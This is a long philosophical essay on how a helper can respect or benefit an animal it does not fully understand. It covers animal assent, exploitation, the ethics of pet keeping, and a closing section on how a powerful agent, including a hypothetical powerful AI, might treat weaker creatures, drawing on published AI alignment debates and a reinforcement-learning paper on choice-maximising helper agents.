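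One of Pepper and Healey's examples fits awkwardly with the rule against threats. They say a dog may reluctantly assent to a bath because it doesn't want to be banished to the kitchen. But if the owner uses the kitchen as a threat, the dog seems to be assenting under threat of deprivation. Pepper and Healey leave open how much pressure makes assent invalid.

The same question arises for the macaques that chose between working in their home cage and in a dark room, since the laboratory controlled how much they drank. Pepper and Healey mostly set such cases aside, because they think confining animals for research is already incompatible with respecting them. Kantin and Wendler (2015), in *Is There a Role for Assent or Dissent in Animal Research?*, point out that the usual rules for animal research are meant to minimise burdens and harms, without regard to whether the animals assent or dissent.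 They argue that researchers have an additional reason to respect dissent, at least from animals whose agency matters morally.

### A cat in the snow

Pepper and Healey imagine a man called Dan who looks after a stray cat, Hubert, during a harsh Canadian winter. When Dan sees Hubert in the yard, he opens the door and calls him. Hubert usually comes in to eat and get warm, and Dan lets him out whenever Hubert wants to go. But sometimes Hubert prefers to sit in the snow.

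Pepper and Healey think Dan would violate Hubert's rights by carrying him indoors, even though Hubert might get frostbite or be hit by a car. Hubert knows he can come in, and Dan is confident that he understands the risks of staying out. Dan's belief that Hubert would be better off inside, however sensible, is therefore irrelevant.

In a second version, a deadly virus is spreading among the local street cats. A vaccine would protect Hubert without hurting him much, but Dan would have to catch him and hold him against his will. Pepper and Healey think Dan may do so. Hubert can't understand what the vaccine is for, and Dan can't explain it to him, so Hubert isn't competent to make this decision, and Dan can take his welfare into account again.

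They distinguish this from lacking information. A patient whose doctor hasn't yet explained an operation can't give valid consent to it, but she is still competent to decide, because the doctor can explain. Similarly, if Jay had never seen a brush, Karen could show him one and let him find out what it does.

It is hard to separate cases like the snow, which Hubert seems to understand, from cases like the vaccine, which he doesn't. He may know that cars are loud and fast without knowing that one could kill him. He knows what cold is like, but probably not that frostbite could cost him the tips of his ears. He has lived with these dangers all his life, but that doesn't mean he understands them. Suppose Dan hears that the temperature will drop to minus 30 overnight. Dan can't explain the forecast to Hubert any more than he could explain the virus, so by the same reasoning it seems he could carry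 Hubert inside.

That would make Hubert's authority depend on how much Dan knows. A vet who could think of many ways for a cat to die on a winter night would have reason to override a choice that a less knowledgeable neighbour would have to respect.

Pepper and Healey could reply that people also make decisions without understanding every risk. A base jumper doesn't lose the right to jump because he has never read the accident statistics. But someone could show him the statistics, and nobody can do that for Hubert. Pepper and Healey require only sufficient understanding, and they don't settle how much is sufficient. One way to fill this gap is to ask, as Janssens does about the sow, what Hubert would choose if he could foresee the consequences. Dan would then be relying on an idealised desire, with the difficulties that brings.

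Hubert's struggles against the vaccination still matter. Catching him will frighten him, and Pepper and Healey think getting what he wants may also be good for him in itself. Dan can weigh both against the risk that Hubert will die of the virus, and here the risk easily outweighs them.

An animal's resistance can sometimes determine what we should do, even when the animal lacks the authority to decide. Pepper and Healey describe a cat called Sorensen, whose vet recommends surgery for a condition that isn't life-threatening. Without it, he may have minor discomfort or find it harder to move around. But he is terrified of the vet, and his last visit was traumatic. He can't understand the reasons for the operation, so the decision isn't his. Even so, his owner, Kristin, may rightly decide against it, because the fear and distress would harm him more than the operation would help him.

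Dan leaves Hubert in the snow because the choice is Hubert's, whereas Kristin leaves Sorensen at home because she has weighed up what is best for him. She might decide differently if the vet found a way to keep him calm. She also needs to know more than Dan does, because she has to compare an afternoon of terror with years of stiffness, and she can't feel either on a cat's behalf.

The same operation might be right for a more relaxed patient. In *Dissenting Animals*, Johnson describes her 14-year-old Cairn terrier, Oscar, who loves going to the vet. He seems to her to know that the vet is there to help, and to assent to his consultations. She has known him long enough to be sure that he goes willingly. It is harder to be sure that he understands why the vet is prodding him, since he may simply like the vet. Whether he understands may not matter much for a routine examination, but it would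 matter for an operation.

### Two oxen in Vermont

A helper who knows an animal well may also have her own reasons for hearing a yes. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, whose work Pepper and Healey build on, argue that domesticated animals should be our fellow citizens, with a say in how they live. An animal can't vote or make a speech, so its say depends on people who can interpret what it wants and help it act on that. In the GBS Schweiz interview *Will Kymlicka on Animal Co-Citizens*, Kymlicka points out that the same problem arises for groups such as children and people with cognitive disabilities. He mentions "dependent agency" as one of the models that people have developed for these groups. In this model, someone can have her own view of what is good, and show it through gestures, expressions and sounds, but need companions she trusts to recognise it and help her pursue it.

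Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014), in *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, accept that a creature's yes and no can stand in for understanding only if the people interpreting them act in good faith. Their example is Bill and Lou, two oxen who ploughed the fields at Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. When Lou injured his leg, Bill refused to work with another ox. The college decided to kill them both and serve them as hamburgers in its cafeteria. A nearby sanctuary offered to take them for free, but the college refused, partly on the grounds that the oxen would find the move too stressful and would be better off dead.

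Kymlicka and Donaldson dismiss this as a self-serving projection, and they seem right. They think Bill was making clear that he wanted to retire with Lou. This interpretation is kinder, but Bill's refusal doesn't establish it. He might have been willing to pull a cart alone, or to plough again once he got used to the new ox.

Their account also casts doubt on how much a helper can learn from familiarity alone. Students and handlers worked beside Bill and Lou and trusted the huge oxen not to trample them. Yet Kymlicka and Donaldson say the college had no credible way to find out whether the oxen liked ploughing, or would have preferred to keep a meadow mown or pull cartloads of turnips to market.

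Kymlicka and Donaldson think people rarely offer animals the choices that would answer such questions. Researchers may compare the stress hormones of pigs fattened in pens and in stalls, but they take for granted that the pigs will be raised for meat. Kymlicka and Donaldson would first ask whether an animal wants anything to do with people, and would let it safely and gradually explore other ways of living. They expect that most horses would choose to spend less time with humans and many dogs would choose more.

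In *Doing Politics with Animals*, Meijer interviews Donaldson about a later book that describes a troop of olive baboons. After tuberculosis killed the troop's aggressive, high-ranking males, the survivors lived more peacefully and kept it that way. Donaldson interprets this as a judgement the baboons made by experiencing an alternative. The oxen Bill and Lou may never have had an alternative to judge. Someone who has watched an ox plough for ten years knows a lot about how he ploughs, but not what he would do if he were free to choose.

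Donaldson tells Meijer that many critics of *Zoopolis*, her 2011 book with Kymlicka, were not persuaded that animals are political agents. They argued that a political agent has to intend to change how its society works, and that animals probably don't think about politics so abstractly. Donaldson replies that animals can change how their group lives through what they willingly do, whether or not they think of it as politics. The handlers could see that Bill was refusing without settling this dispute, and his refusal gave them a reason to stop even if he didn't mean it as a message to the college.

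### When standing still means nothing

Kymlicka and Donaldson think animals eventually give up trying to communicate with people who don't listen. An animal that has given up can be easy to handle, and its owner may think it is content.

Pepper and Healey recognise this danger, which is familiar from medical ethics, where critics worry that vulnerable people may be too frightened to refuse. They say helpers should consider why an animal is putting up with something, and look for more positive signs of assent when more is at stake. But they also think some reluctant assent is genuine, so a helper can't count every quiet animal as refusing, and the owner of a limp rabbit may sincerely think it has agreed.

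An animal's passivity is poor evidence that it assents to what is being done to it. In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to dogs in harnesses. Some of the dogs could stop the shocks by pressing a panel, while others received the same shocks but couldn't stop them. The researchers later put the dogs in a box where they could escape further shocks by jumping over a barrier. Most of the dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks soon learned to jump. Most of the others did not, and many just lay there and whined. Psychologists call this learned helplessness.

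Suppose a groomer thinks there is a 50% chance that a dog minds being clipped, and that a dog that doesn't mind will always stand still. If dogs that mind have learned that struggling works, and so struggle 90% of the time, then seeing the dog stand still lowers the chance that it minds to about 9%. But if they have learned that struggling is useless, and so struggle only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 47%, and the groomer has learned almost nothing from the dog's stillness. If the dog struggles, however, she knows that it minds, whatever its history.

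An animal's no can still be informative after its yes has stopped meaning much. The Open Sanctuary Project's *An Introduction to Fostering Agency in Farmed Animals at Your Animal Sanctuary* lists helplessness, fear and anxiety among the effects of denying animals choices. If that is right, a helper should be most suspicious of compliance from animals that have had the least say in their lives.

A helper can try to make an animal's yes mean more by showing it that refusing works. For example, she can put the brush away the first time a dog backs off, then see whether the dog comes back when she takes the brush out again. This may not be enough for an animal with severe learned helplessness. Seligman and his colleagues got helpless dogs to escape by repeatedly dragging them over the barrier until they started to jump by themselves. The researchers had to force the dogs to move before the dogs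 could make a meaningful choice. A helper who never used force might leave such an animal helpless.

Even a confident animal may be unable to refuse the whole arrangement. Jay can refuse the brush but can't leave Karen. Healey and Pepper later argued against keeping pets at all, partly because pets have no real way to leave.

### What Karen has to know about Jay

Dan can respect Hubert's choice without much experiential or evaluative understanding. He doesn't need to know what snow feels like to a cat or see what is good about sitting in it. Pepper and Healey's view therefore has the advantage of protecting choices that make no sense to the helper, such as a dog's choice to roll in dead fish.

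Karen does need predictive understanding, because she has to know what Jay's signals predict. If he backs away from the brush, she needs to tell whether he is refusing or starting a game. She also needs to know what he knows, which she can't tell from his behaviour alone. He might jump into the car because he understands that they are going somewhere, or because he has smelled a biscuit on the back seat.

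She can often find out by letting him go through the whole trip and then offering it again. If Jay has been on twenty trips and still gets in when there is no biscuit, she has good reason to think he knows what he is agreeing to. The keeper could do the same with her octopus. The first time it climbs onto her hand, it can't know that she will lift it into another tank. If she always gives it a way back, and it keeps climbing on, its behaviour starts to look like assent. This method doesn't work for an operation that happens only once.

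Karen also has to know which facts matter. Suppose she drives Jay to a kennel and leaves him there for two weeks. He gets into the car as happily as ever and understands that they are going for a drive, but he doesn't know he will be left at the kennel, which is the one thing he would care about. A mistake about the route wouldn't matter. To tell the two apart, Karen needs some idea of what is important to Jay. She can learn some of this from how he reacted to the kennel last time, but it is still a modest kind of evaluative understanding, and she can't judge whether his assent is valid without it.

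A helper needs much more understanding when the animal isn't competent to decide. If the wounded octopus clamped in its pot can't understand the treatment, the keeper may, on Pepper and Healey's view, override its refusal for a good enough reason. But she then has to weigh its fear against its wound, as Kristin did for Sorensen, and she knows far less about an octopus's fear than Kristin does about a cat's.

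Respecting an animal's choice is also different from benefiting the animal. If Dan leaves Hubert outside and Hubert loses an ear to frostbite, Dan hasn't violated Hubert's rights, but he hasn't made him better off either. Dan could put a box of straw in the yard without overriding anything Hubert wants. He is more likely to think of this if he has some idea why a cat would rather stay out.

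## Is it enough not to exploit?

A keeper who can't tell what her octopus wants can still ask what she is getting out of it. If she lures it into a floodlit tank to please paying visitors, she knows she is after their money, even if she has no idea what the light is like for the octopus. The rule against exploitation looks easier to follow than the rule about giving a creature what it chooses, because it requires her to examine her own conduct, which she knows much better than she knows an octopus. It also looks safer, because declining to profit from another creature seems to risk very little, whereas acting on a wrong guess about what it wants can harm it.

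But exploitation means taking *unfair* advantage, and so far the keeper knows only that she has an advantage. Any aquarium that charges for entry gains something from every animal in it. To find out whether the advantage is unfair, she has to know something about the octopus's side of the arrangement. How much she has to know depends on what makes an advantage unfair.

### A collie who loves her work

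Suppose a hill farmer has a border collie called Meg. When he picks up his stick, she is already at the gate, and if he goes without her, she whines until he comes back. The sheep she gathers in a morning would take two people all day to gather. In return she gets food, a dry kennel and a vet when she needs one.

Alan Wertheimer held that exploiters take unfair advantage of people who may still gain from the deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) illustrates this with a hiker, lost in the desert, who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She is better off than she would be without the water, but worse off than if she had paid a fair price. So Meg's enthusiasm and good health don't prove that the farmer isn't exploiting her. He has to show that she does as well out of the arrangement as she should, not only that she does better with him than without him.

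Judging fairness by whether the gains are split equally gives a strange result for the hiker. If she values her life at $1 million, the sale creates a gain of about $1 million and she gets 99.9% of it, so by this test she is exploiting the man who sold her the water. The test gives the same result for Meg. She would starve without the farmer's food, so even a meagre bowl gives her nearly all the gain, and a farmer who fed her on scraps could complain that she was taking advantage of him.

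Wertheimer's own standard was the price that something would fetch in a competitive market where neither side could take advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. Meg can't offer her services to the farm next door, so there is no such market for her work. The nearest substitute is to imagine several farms competing for her and an agent bargaining for her. The agent might insist on rest in hot weather, regular checks on her hips and a place by the stove when she is old. But he would have to know what a collie enjoys and how the work harms her, and he couldn't learn about the harm from her behaviour if she is keen enough to run on a sore leg. The farmer therefore needs about as much understanding to apply Wertheimer's standard to Meg as he would need to help her.

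The political philosopher Robert Goodin described exploitation as "playing for advantage in situations where it is inappropriate to do so". In his view, exploitation breaks a moral rule that we should protect the vulnerable, however they became vulnerable. Meg is vulnerable to the farmer because she depends on him for everything and goes when he whistles. If he sends her up the hill when she is lame, knowing she won't refuse, he is exploiting her, even if he feeds her well.

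On Goodin's account, the farmer has to know what could hurt the dog, but he doesn't have to work out a fair wage for her. Knowing what could hurt her is mostly predictive understanding, and a vet or an older farmer can supply much of it. This makes Goodin's version of the rule easier for an ignorant helper to follow, though the helper still needs to know something about the other creature.

The two accounts also give different reasons for looking after Meg when she can no longer work. On Wertheimer's account, the farmer may owe her a comfortable old age as part of a fair return for her work. On Goodin's, he owes it because she still depends on him, and he would owe the same to a dog that had always been too afraid of sheep to work.

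Benjamin Ferguson adds a condition that makes the rule easier to keep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people exploit someone only if they gain unfairly and believe, or ought to believe, that their gains wrong that person. The farmer who works Meg therefore can't excuse himself by never asking a vet. If Meg has a painful hip disease that no vet could have detected, though, he isn't exploiting her on Ferguson's account. That seems right as a judgement of the farmer, but it means the rule doesn't protect Meg from being worked in pain.

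### Wants that somebody made

Meg's eagerness is good evidence that she likes her work, but it also suits the farmer, because generations of shepherds bred from the keenest dogs. If a helper, or people like him, produced the want he now satisfies, then satisfying it is weaker evidence that he is being good to the creature.

Philosophers first worried about this in people. Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He called such preferences adaptive, meaning that people come, without intending to, to want only what they can get. He distinguished this from learning. Someone who has tried both the city and the country and learned that she prefers the country should still prefer it after moving back to the city, whereas someone who has only adapted will prefer whichever place she is stuck in.

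A farmer could apply this distinction to the battery hens that came to prefer an outdoor run after getting used to it. He could put them back in cages for a month and then offer the choice again. If they still choose the run, they have probably learned something about it. If they choose the cage, they may just prefer whatever housing they are used to, and he shouldn't treat either choice as their considered view.

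In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described meeting severely malnourished women near Mahabubnagar in southern India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they had apparently felt no anger about these conditions and hadn't thought of themselves as malnourished. A helper who gave them only what they asked for would have left them hungry. Nussbaum concluded that satisfied desires can't be the only measure of how well people are doing, and that we also have to look at what they are able to do and be. A helper could have recognised the problem without deep insight into the women's lives, just by knowing how much food a body needs.

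Breeding is a harder case than adaptation because the animal never had any other wants. Meg has no wants from before she cared about sheep that we could compare with what she wants now.

In the slides *…Are Blind Chickens the Answer?*, Paul Thompson quotes a puzzle he put to American radio listeners in 2001. A strain of chickens that is blind by accident seems to mind crowding less than ordinary chickens do. If all that matters is each bird's welfare, filling crowded barns with blind chickens would be more humane. Yet almost everybody he asked thought this was horrendous. He uses "blind chickens" to mean any attempt to relieve animals' stress by breeding out their senses or drives, or by changing how their species normally behaves.

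The factual part of the puzzle is less certain than it sounds. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) reports that the discussion had relied on one experiment from 1985, in which Ali and Cheng compared blind and sighted hens between the ages of 20 and 28 weeks. The blind hens laid more eggs on less feed and didn't peck out each other's feathers or eat each other, as hens in large flocks sometimes do.

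Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, also looked at chicks and concluded that blindness was likely to harm their welfare. In a follow-up experiment that Sandøe and colleagues describe, nearly 30% of one blind strain died, compared with 4% of sighted birds. Blind birds walked in circles, pecked at the air and bumped into things. Hens blind since hatching spent only 8.2% of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 21.2% for sighted adults. The blind birds also kept together less, which the researchers think is more likely because they wanted company and couldn't find it than because they had lost interest in it. They suggest that the blind hens did well in 1985 partly because the sighted hens in that experiment were doing so badly.

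A farmer who saw only that his blind hens put up with crowding could easily have missed all this. To look for it, the researchers had to know that chickens like to stay with their flock and do the same things at the same time.

Breeders might still produce a strain that is content in a crowded barn, and the usual objections to that are surprisingly weak. Sandøe and colleagues point out that someone who counts only satisfied preferences has no grounds to object, since a hen can't be frustrated by not having a desire. A hedonist can at least count the pleasure the hen would have had from the missing activity. A defender of animal rights can object to blinding a sighted hen, but a hen bred to be blind has lost nothing, and different breeding would have produced a different hen. Appealing to the hen's nature may not help either, because breeders have changed it. Bernard Rollin, who argued that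 animals should be able to live according to their natures, saw no moral problem in changing those natures if it made the animals happier and harmed nobody else.

Sandøe and colleagues conclude that if farms will crowd hens anyway, opponents of using blind hens have to explain why hens should suffer more for the sake of a principle. They allow one practical objection, that contented blind hens might remove the pressure to build better barns.

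Thompson mentions the objection that, whether or not the hen is harmed, people who would alter an animal in any way at all to protect their profits have a fault of character. The idea of exploitation helps explain this objection. A farmer who breeds hens to mind crowding less can spend less on satisfying them and keep the savings, but he is no more generous to them than before. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an hour's labour is worth $10 to an employer, the worker could barely live on $2, and the employer pays $3. Of the $8 they gain between them, the employer keeps $7. He would still keep $7 if he could raise workers who felt perfectly happy on $3.

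Meg's breeders also gave her a want that makes money for farmers, but they didn't make her easier to please. A collie that loves herding needs more from her owner than a dog that is happy on a rug, and she gets a pleasure from a good morning's work that the other dog may never have. Once she exists, it would be unkind to leave her in the kennel, just as it would be cruel to withhold the drug from Parfit's addict. To tell whether breeders have added to an animal's life or taken away from it, a helper has to compare it with the other lives such an animal could enjoy. That comparison requires some evaluative understanding, because the animal's own wants are what the helper is assessing.

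### Three complaints on behalf of pets

Healey and Pepper think that asking whether pets have good lives leaves out the power people have over them. An owner decides what a pet eats, where it sleeps, whether it breeds and often when it dies. In *Pets, Power and Legitimacy*, published in December 2025, they argue that this power is illegitimate, by which they mean that pets have unanswered moral complaints against it. They attribute three such complaints to pets.

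One is that owners disregard a pet's moral independence. Like a person, an animal with its own experiences and preferences has its own life to lead and isn't there for others to use. Healey and Pepper infer that anyone who holds power over another has to justify it by the other's interests alone. Parents may love bringing up children, but their authority has to be justified by what is good for the child. By this standard, the farmer can't cite his sheep to justify his power over Meg. He may still benefit from her work, as long as he could justify the power without that benefit.

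He will probably reply that Meg can't look after herself. Healey and Pepper answer with a story about Anna, who pushes a child into a pond so that she can order the bystanders about during the rescue. Only she knows the area well enough to direct them, so they have to obey her to save the child, but her power is still illegitimate because she is to blame for the emergency. In the same way, people ought to look after the pets that already exist, but they can't justify pet keeping by a dependence they keep creating. No living owner started the domestication of dogs, but owners are responsible for continuing it, just as men born in the early 19th century were responsible for maintaining the institutions that gave them power over women, which they hadn't invented either.

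One weakness of the comparison with Anna is that pushing a child into a pond is wrong whatever happens next, while it is still disputed whether bringing a dependent dog into the world is wrong. Calling people culpable for doing so assumes part of what Healey and Pepper want to show. Parents create dependents too, and few people blame them for it. Healey and Pepper reply that parents are supposed to make their children independent, while everyone expects a pet to stay under its owner's control for life. They add that whatever gives people the right to have children doesn't obviously give them a right to breed dogs. These differences are real, but they don't yet show that dog breeders have done something comparable to what Anna did, so the argument has to rely more on the other two complaints.

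The complaint about control relies on Healey and Pepper's view that animals have an interest in running their own lives. An owner who yanks a dog back by its collar sets back that interest. She may be saving it from a car, but Healey and Pepper point out that the dog needs saving only because people made it live beside a road.

The remaining complaint is about risk. People with power over an animal may misjudge its interests, ignore them or use it for their own ends. Healey and Pepper borrow from Goodin four signs that a relationship of dependence is especially dangerous:

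- One side has much more power than the other.
- The weaker side needs what the relationship provides in order to protect its vital interests.
- It can't get those things anywhere else.
- The stronger side can give or withhold them as it likes.

Meg's relationship with the farmer shows all four, however kind he is. This complaint makes a helper's ignorance matter in a new way. An owner who doesn't understand her animal is more likely to harm it by mistake, and her mistakes can do more harm the more power she has over it. So the less she understands, the stronger her reason not to acquire that power.

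Healey and Pepper conclude that people have a strong moral reason to abolish pet keeping. They don't want humans and animals to live entirely apart, and they leave open how the practice should end.

Many defenders of animals disagree. Healey and Pepper cite Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, Christine Korsgaard and Martha Nussbaum as philosophers who think people can keep pets and respect their rights, though not in the way many owners keep them now. Donaldson and Kymlicka called Gary Francione's earlier argument for abolition "not intellectually sustainable". They deny that depending on others is degrading in itself, and think domesticated animals are entitled to a place in the societies that people brought them into.

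Donaldson and Kymlicka also object, as does Nussbaum, that people could end pet keeping only by coercively interfering with animals' reproduction. Healey and Pepper reply that pet owners control their animals' breeding anyway. That is a fair criticism of present-day owners, most of whom would readily have a cat neutered. But someone could accept limits on how many litters a dog has and still object to stopping all dogs from having any. Korsgaard, like Donaldson and Kymlicka, doubts that abolition is feasible. Healey and Pepper answer that being hard to end doesn't make a practice just.

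The defenders may do best to accept that power over a pet must be justified by the pet's own interests, and then argue that it can be. Plenty of dogs seem to want human company very much, and a dog that lives with attentive people may do better than it would on its own. This could justify keeping the dogs that already exist. It is harder to justify breeding more of them for their own sake, because a puppy that doesn't exist yet has no interests to serve. Rights theorists faced the same difficulty when they tried to explain how breeders wrong the blind hen by producing it blind.

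### Whether restraint does any good

A traveller who passes the lost hiker without offering her any water doesn't exploit her, but she dies of thirst, whereas the man who charges her $1,000 for water saves her life. Some philosophers infer that if people are free to leave someone alone, making a deal with her can't be worse, provided both sides agree to it and gain from it and it harms nobody else. Most writers on exploitation doubt this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Those who accept it can conclude either that overcharging is less bad than it seems or that walking past is worse than it seems. In the desert case, the comparison makes walking past look much worse.

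Someone can avoid exploiting a creature and still do it no good, or even seriously neglect it. Suppose the keeper decides that her floodlit shows are exploitative and stops them, but does nothing else. The water in the tank will go bad and the octopus will die. She won't have exploited it, since on most accounts an exploiter has to gain something from the victim, and she gains nothing.

Leaving an octopus alone might be enough if it lives in the sea, where it can find its own crabs. The keeper doesn't need to understand it to do that. But the octopus in her tank depends on her for food, and most recipients of help also can't meet their needs on their own.

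Goodin argues in *Protecting the Vulnerable* that people have responsibilities towards anyone who is vulnerable to their actions and choices, not only those to whom they have made promises. *The Vulnerability Principle*, a blog post on his theory, explains that these responsibilities include preventing harm as well as not causing it. On Goodin's view, then, the keeper must help the octopus, not only avoid exploiting it. Its dependence on her is a reason both not to take advantage of it and to change its water. To change the water properly, she has to know what is in it and what an octopus can tolerate.

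Restraint can still be benevolent, because benevolence is a matter of motive. Two farmers might both turn down a collie puppy from a neighbour. One doesn't want to pay for the food. The other would love a second dog, but he has too few sheep to keep it busy and thinks it would be miserable. Only the second is being benevolent, although both have done the same thing. Whether he has done the puppy any good depends on who takes it instead.

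His benevolence relies on knowing something about collies, but the keeper's could rely on much less. If someone offered her a second octopus, she might refuse because she has never worked out what the first one wants and doesn't want to risk making another unhappy. She would be acting for the animal's sake, and she would only need to understand how little she knows about octopuses and how completely the new one would depend on her. She can't do the same for the octopus she already has, because it still needs her to feed it.

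## What should a much stronger agent do for one it does not understand?

The keeper has to keep feeding the octopus in her tank, but people with power over animals are often free to do nothing. Suppose a harbour authority wants to build a new quay, and its divers find a colony of wild octopuses living in dens among heaps of old scallop shells. The octopuses can feed themselves, but the authority could accidentally bury them all in concrete, and they cannot bargain with it or fight back. Its staff would like to do right by the octopuses but know no more about them than the keeper does.

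They could try to give the octopuses what they seem to want, for instance by tipping crabs off a boat every morning. They could sink empty pots and pipes for the octopuses to use or ignore. Or they could build the quay further along the coast and stay away. Philosophers and computer scientists have defended versions of all three policies, usually for stranger pairs, such as humans and aliens or machines and humans.

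### Tipping in the crabs

In 2023 Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, who both work on AI safety, argued about the first policy in the comments under Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. They disagreed about what a powerful machine might do to people, but much of the argument was about what it means to care about a weaker creature.

Christiano started from the claim that people care, at least slightly, whether weaker creatures get what they want. People kill cows for some gain, but they wouldn't kill them for an arbitrarily small one. He thought humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on the preferences of whatever weak creatures happened to exist. He also thought people care about the actual cows, and not only about their appearance, which cow-shaped objects might improve on. Caring about the cows means trying to work out what they want, and avoiding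 doing things to them that they would find perverse if they understood.

Soares doubted that this kind of caring implies any one way of treating a creature. A helper could grant the wishes a creature expresses, follow the preferences its choices reveal, or try to work out what it would want after long reflection. These could lead to very different lives. He suggested that if a helper just granted people's wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would end up alive and well.

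He also suspected that people wouldn't be content just to give other creatures what they want. He might pay five dollars to satisfy every fish's preferences, but he would rather spend the money on satisfying them in a way that eventually taught the fish the meaning of friendship. He guessed that people who met a young alien civilisation would also teach it about friendship, rather than grant its desires or leave it to mature on its own.

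Christiano replied that ordinary people would try something else if they found that the creatures they were trying to help really disliked the help. A few utilitarians might go ahead with a plan that its beneficiaries considered as bad as murder, but most people would ask the beneficiaries first.

This lets a helper learn by following the rule about resistance. She can start out knowing very little, make a small change, and reverse it if the recipient objects. She needs enough predictive understanding to recognise an objection, and she has to be able to undo the change, but she doesn't need to know why the recipient objects.

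Soares answered that he worried more about creatures whose preferences aren't very consistent than about help that creatures dislike. Such creatures could endorse each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected if someone had worked out their considered wishes at the start. Suppose a rich benefactor offers a fishing village one new convenience a year, and with each one the villagers lose a tenth of their remaining skills. Every year they think the convenience outweighs the loss, so they accept it. After twenty years they have about 12% of their skills left and can't manage without him. They might have refused if he had offered all twenty conveniences together, but he never heard a complaint that could have made him change his approach.

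Christiano thought that a helper could avoid disaster without working out anyone's considered wishes. In practice, people who try to respect others' preferences often think about autonomy and what the others want now. The benefactor could tell the villagers what they were giving up and let them decide. They might still become dependent on him, but they would have had a chance to foresee it.

Christiano and Soares were partly answering different questions. Christiano asked whether a helper trying to be kind would do something the creatures considered as bad as death. He had in mind creatures that can communicate clearly and are about as consistent as people. Soares asked whether things would go well for the creatures by their own standards, which is much harder to achieve. He pointed out that many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and that some might permanently commit to one if they had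 the power. A helper who respected their autonomy could let them try things out but refuse to make anything permanent. That would sometimes be paternalism, but milder than choosing a philosophy for them.

Soares also raised the case of a baby, who cannot be consulted. If a powerful helper sets out to satisfy the baby's preferences, does it let the baby grow older? The baby wants milk, warmth and its mother. A helper could supply all of these for a thousand years to a baby that stayed three months old, and the baby would never object to not growing up. Most people would be appalled, but to explain why, they need some idea of what is good about growing up, or at least about becoming someone who can make her own decisions. A rule that helpers should leave natural processes alone is not enough, because it would also forbid treating a fever, which parents are right to do.

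The stronger agent could do what the recipient *would* want after the right kind of reflection. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed this as a goal for an extremely powerful machine and called it "coherent extrapolated volition". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on how to treat agents whose values differ from one's own, describes it as doing what existing humans would want if they were idealised, insofar as their idealised selves would agree. The proposal takes idealised desire, which is also a theory of welfare, and uses it as a rule for how to act.

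To follow that instruction, the helper has to know more about the recipients than they know about themselves, and decide what kind of reflection is right. Another participant in the 2023 exchange observed that people who think hard about ethics sometimes reach conclusions that horrify others who have done the same. He added that he didn't really know what it means for a rat to want something. A helper would have to answer that question from its own values, as the owner of the vaccinated dog did. Soares expected that people who extrapolated aliens' wishes would be tempted to steer the process towards friendship.

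The helper must also decide whose wishes to extrapolate. Yudkowsky thought the programmers of a machine that does this should have it extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, not just their own, partly to be fair and partly to avoid being jerks. Carlsmith argues that the same reasons could apply to other minds that share the world with us, even if their values would make the future worse by our standards.

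The harbour staff can't explain anything to the octopuses, so they would have to rely on Christiano's method of trying things and watching for objections. Suppose they tip in crabs every morning and the octopuses eat them. More octopuses survive, until there are too many for the dens and they start to eat each other, even though none ever refused a crab. The staff could have avoided this by learning how food affects the size of a colony. They couldn't get this predictive understanding by watching how eagerly each animal ate.

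### Opening doors

If the staff sink empty pots instead, they don't need to know exactly what any octopus wants. An octopus might use a pot to hunt, hide or lay eggs, and one that has no use for it can swim past.

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) used computer programs to test how one agent can support another without knowing its goals. They drew on the idea that agents with very different goals tend to want some of the same things along the way, such as resources and staying alive. Writers on AI usually treat this as a danger, but if it is true, a helper that makes those things easier to get will probably help, whatever the recipient's goals are.

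The most general of these things, they suggested, is being able to reach many different future states. A state is a complete description of a situation, such as where everyone is standing and whether a door is open. Franzmeyer and colleagues measured a recipient's choice in three ways:

- *Discrete choice* is the number of different states the recipient might be in after a given number of steps.
- *Entropic choice* also takes account of how likely each state is. It is highest when they are all equally likely.
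- *Immediate choice* looks only one step ahead, and measures how evenly the recipient's next move is spread over the moves it could make.

An octopus that might go to any of four dens has a discrete choice of four. If it is equally likely to go to each, its entropic choice is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which den it went to. If it goes to its favourite 97% of the time and to each of the others 1% of the time, its discrete choice is still four, but its entropic choice falls to about 0.24 bits.

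In each test, one program, the leader, had already learned to pursue a goal. The helper then learned by trial and error to give the leader more choice. The researchers judged the helper by how well the leader did.

The first tests took place on a small grid, where the leader's goal was to get an apple. In one layout, a door blocked the way and stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper learned to stand there when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future, but it did nothing useful when it looked only a little way ahead and gave most weight to the present.

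In another layout, the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead end. The leader could get it without help if the helper kept out of the way, and some helpers did. But a helper that looked only a short way ahead, while giving a lot of weight to the future, blocked the entrance. The leader had few places to go once inside, so keeping it out raised the leader's score for choice.

The next test was a foraging game in which two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader's immediate choice averaged 55% of the maximum when its partner cooperated and 19% when its partner moved at random. A helper trained only to increase the leader's immediate choice helped about as well as one rewarded whenever the leader was.

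In a game of tag, three pursuers chased a leader while three helpers tried to protect it. Helpers trained to give the leader more choice learned to get between it and the pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often than when the helpers shared its rewards. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because the helpers got feedback at every step from a score for choice, but got little from the shared reward until a pursuer caught the leader.

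Another test did not involve movement. A helper handed out resources to two consumers, each of which had a use for only two of the three kinds. The consumers failed to get what they were trying to consume about 34% of the time when the helper gave things out at random, but only 7% or 8% when it tried to maximise their choice. A helper trained on what the consumers wanted did no better.

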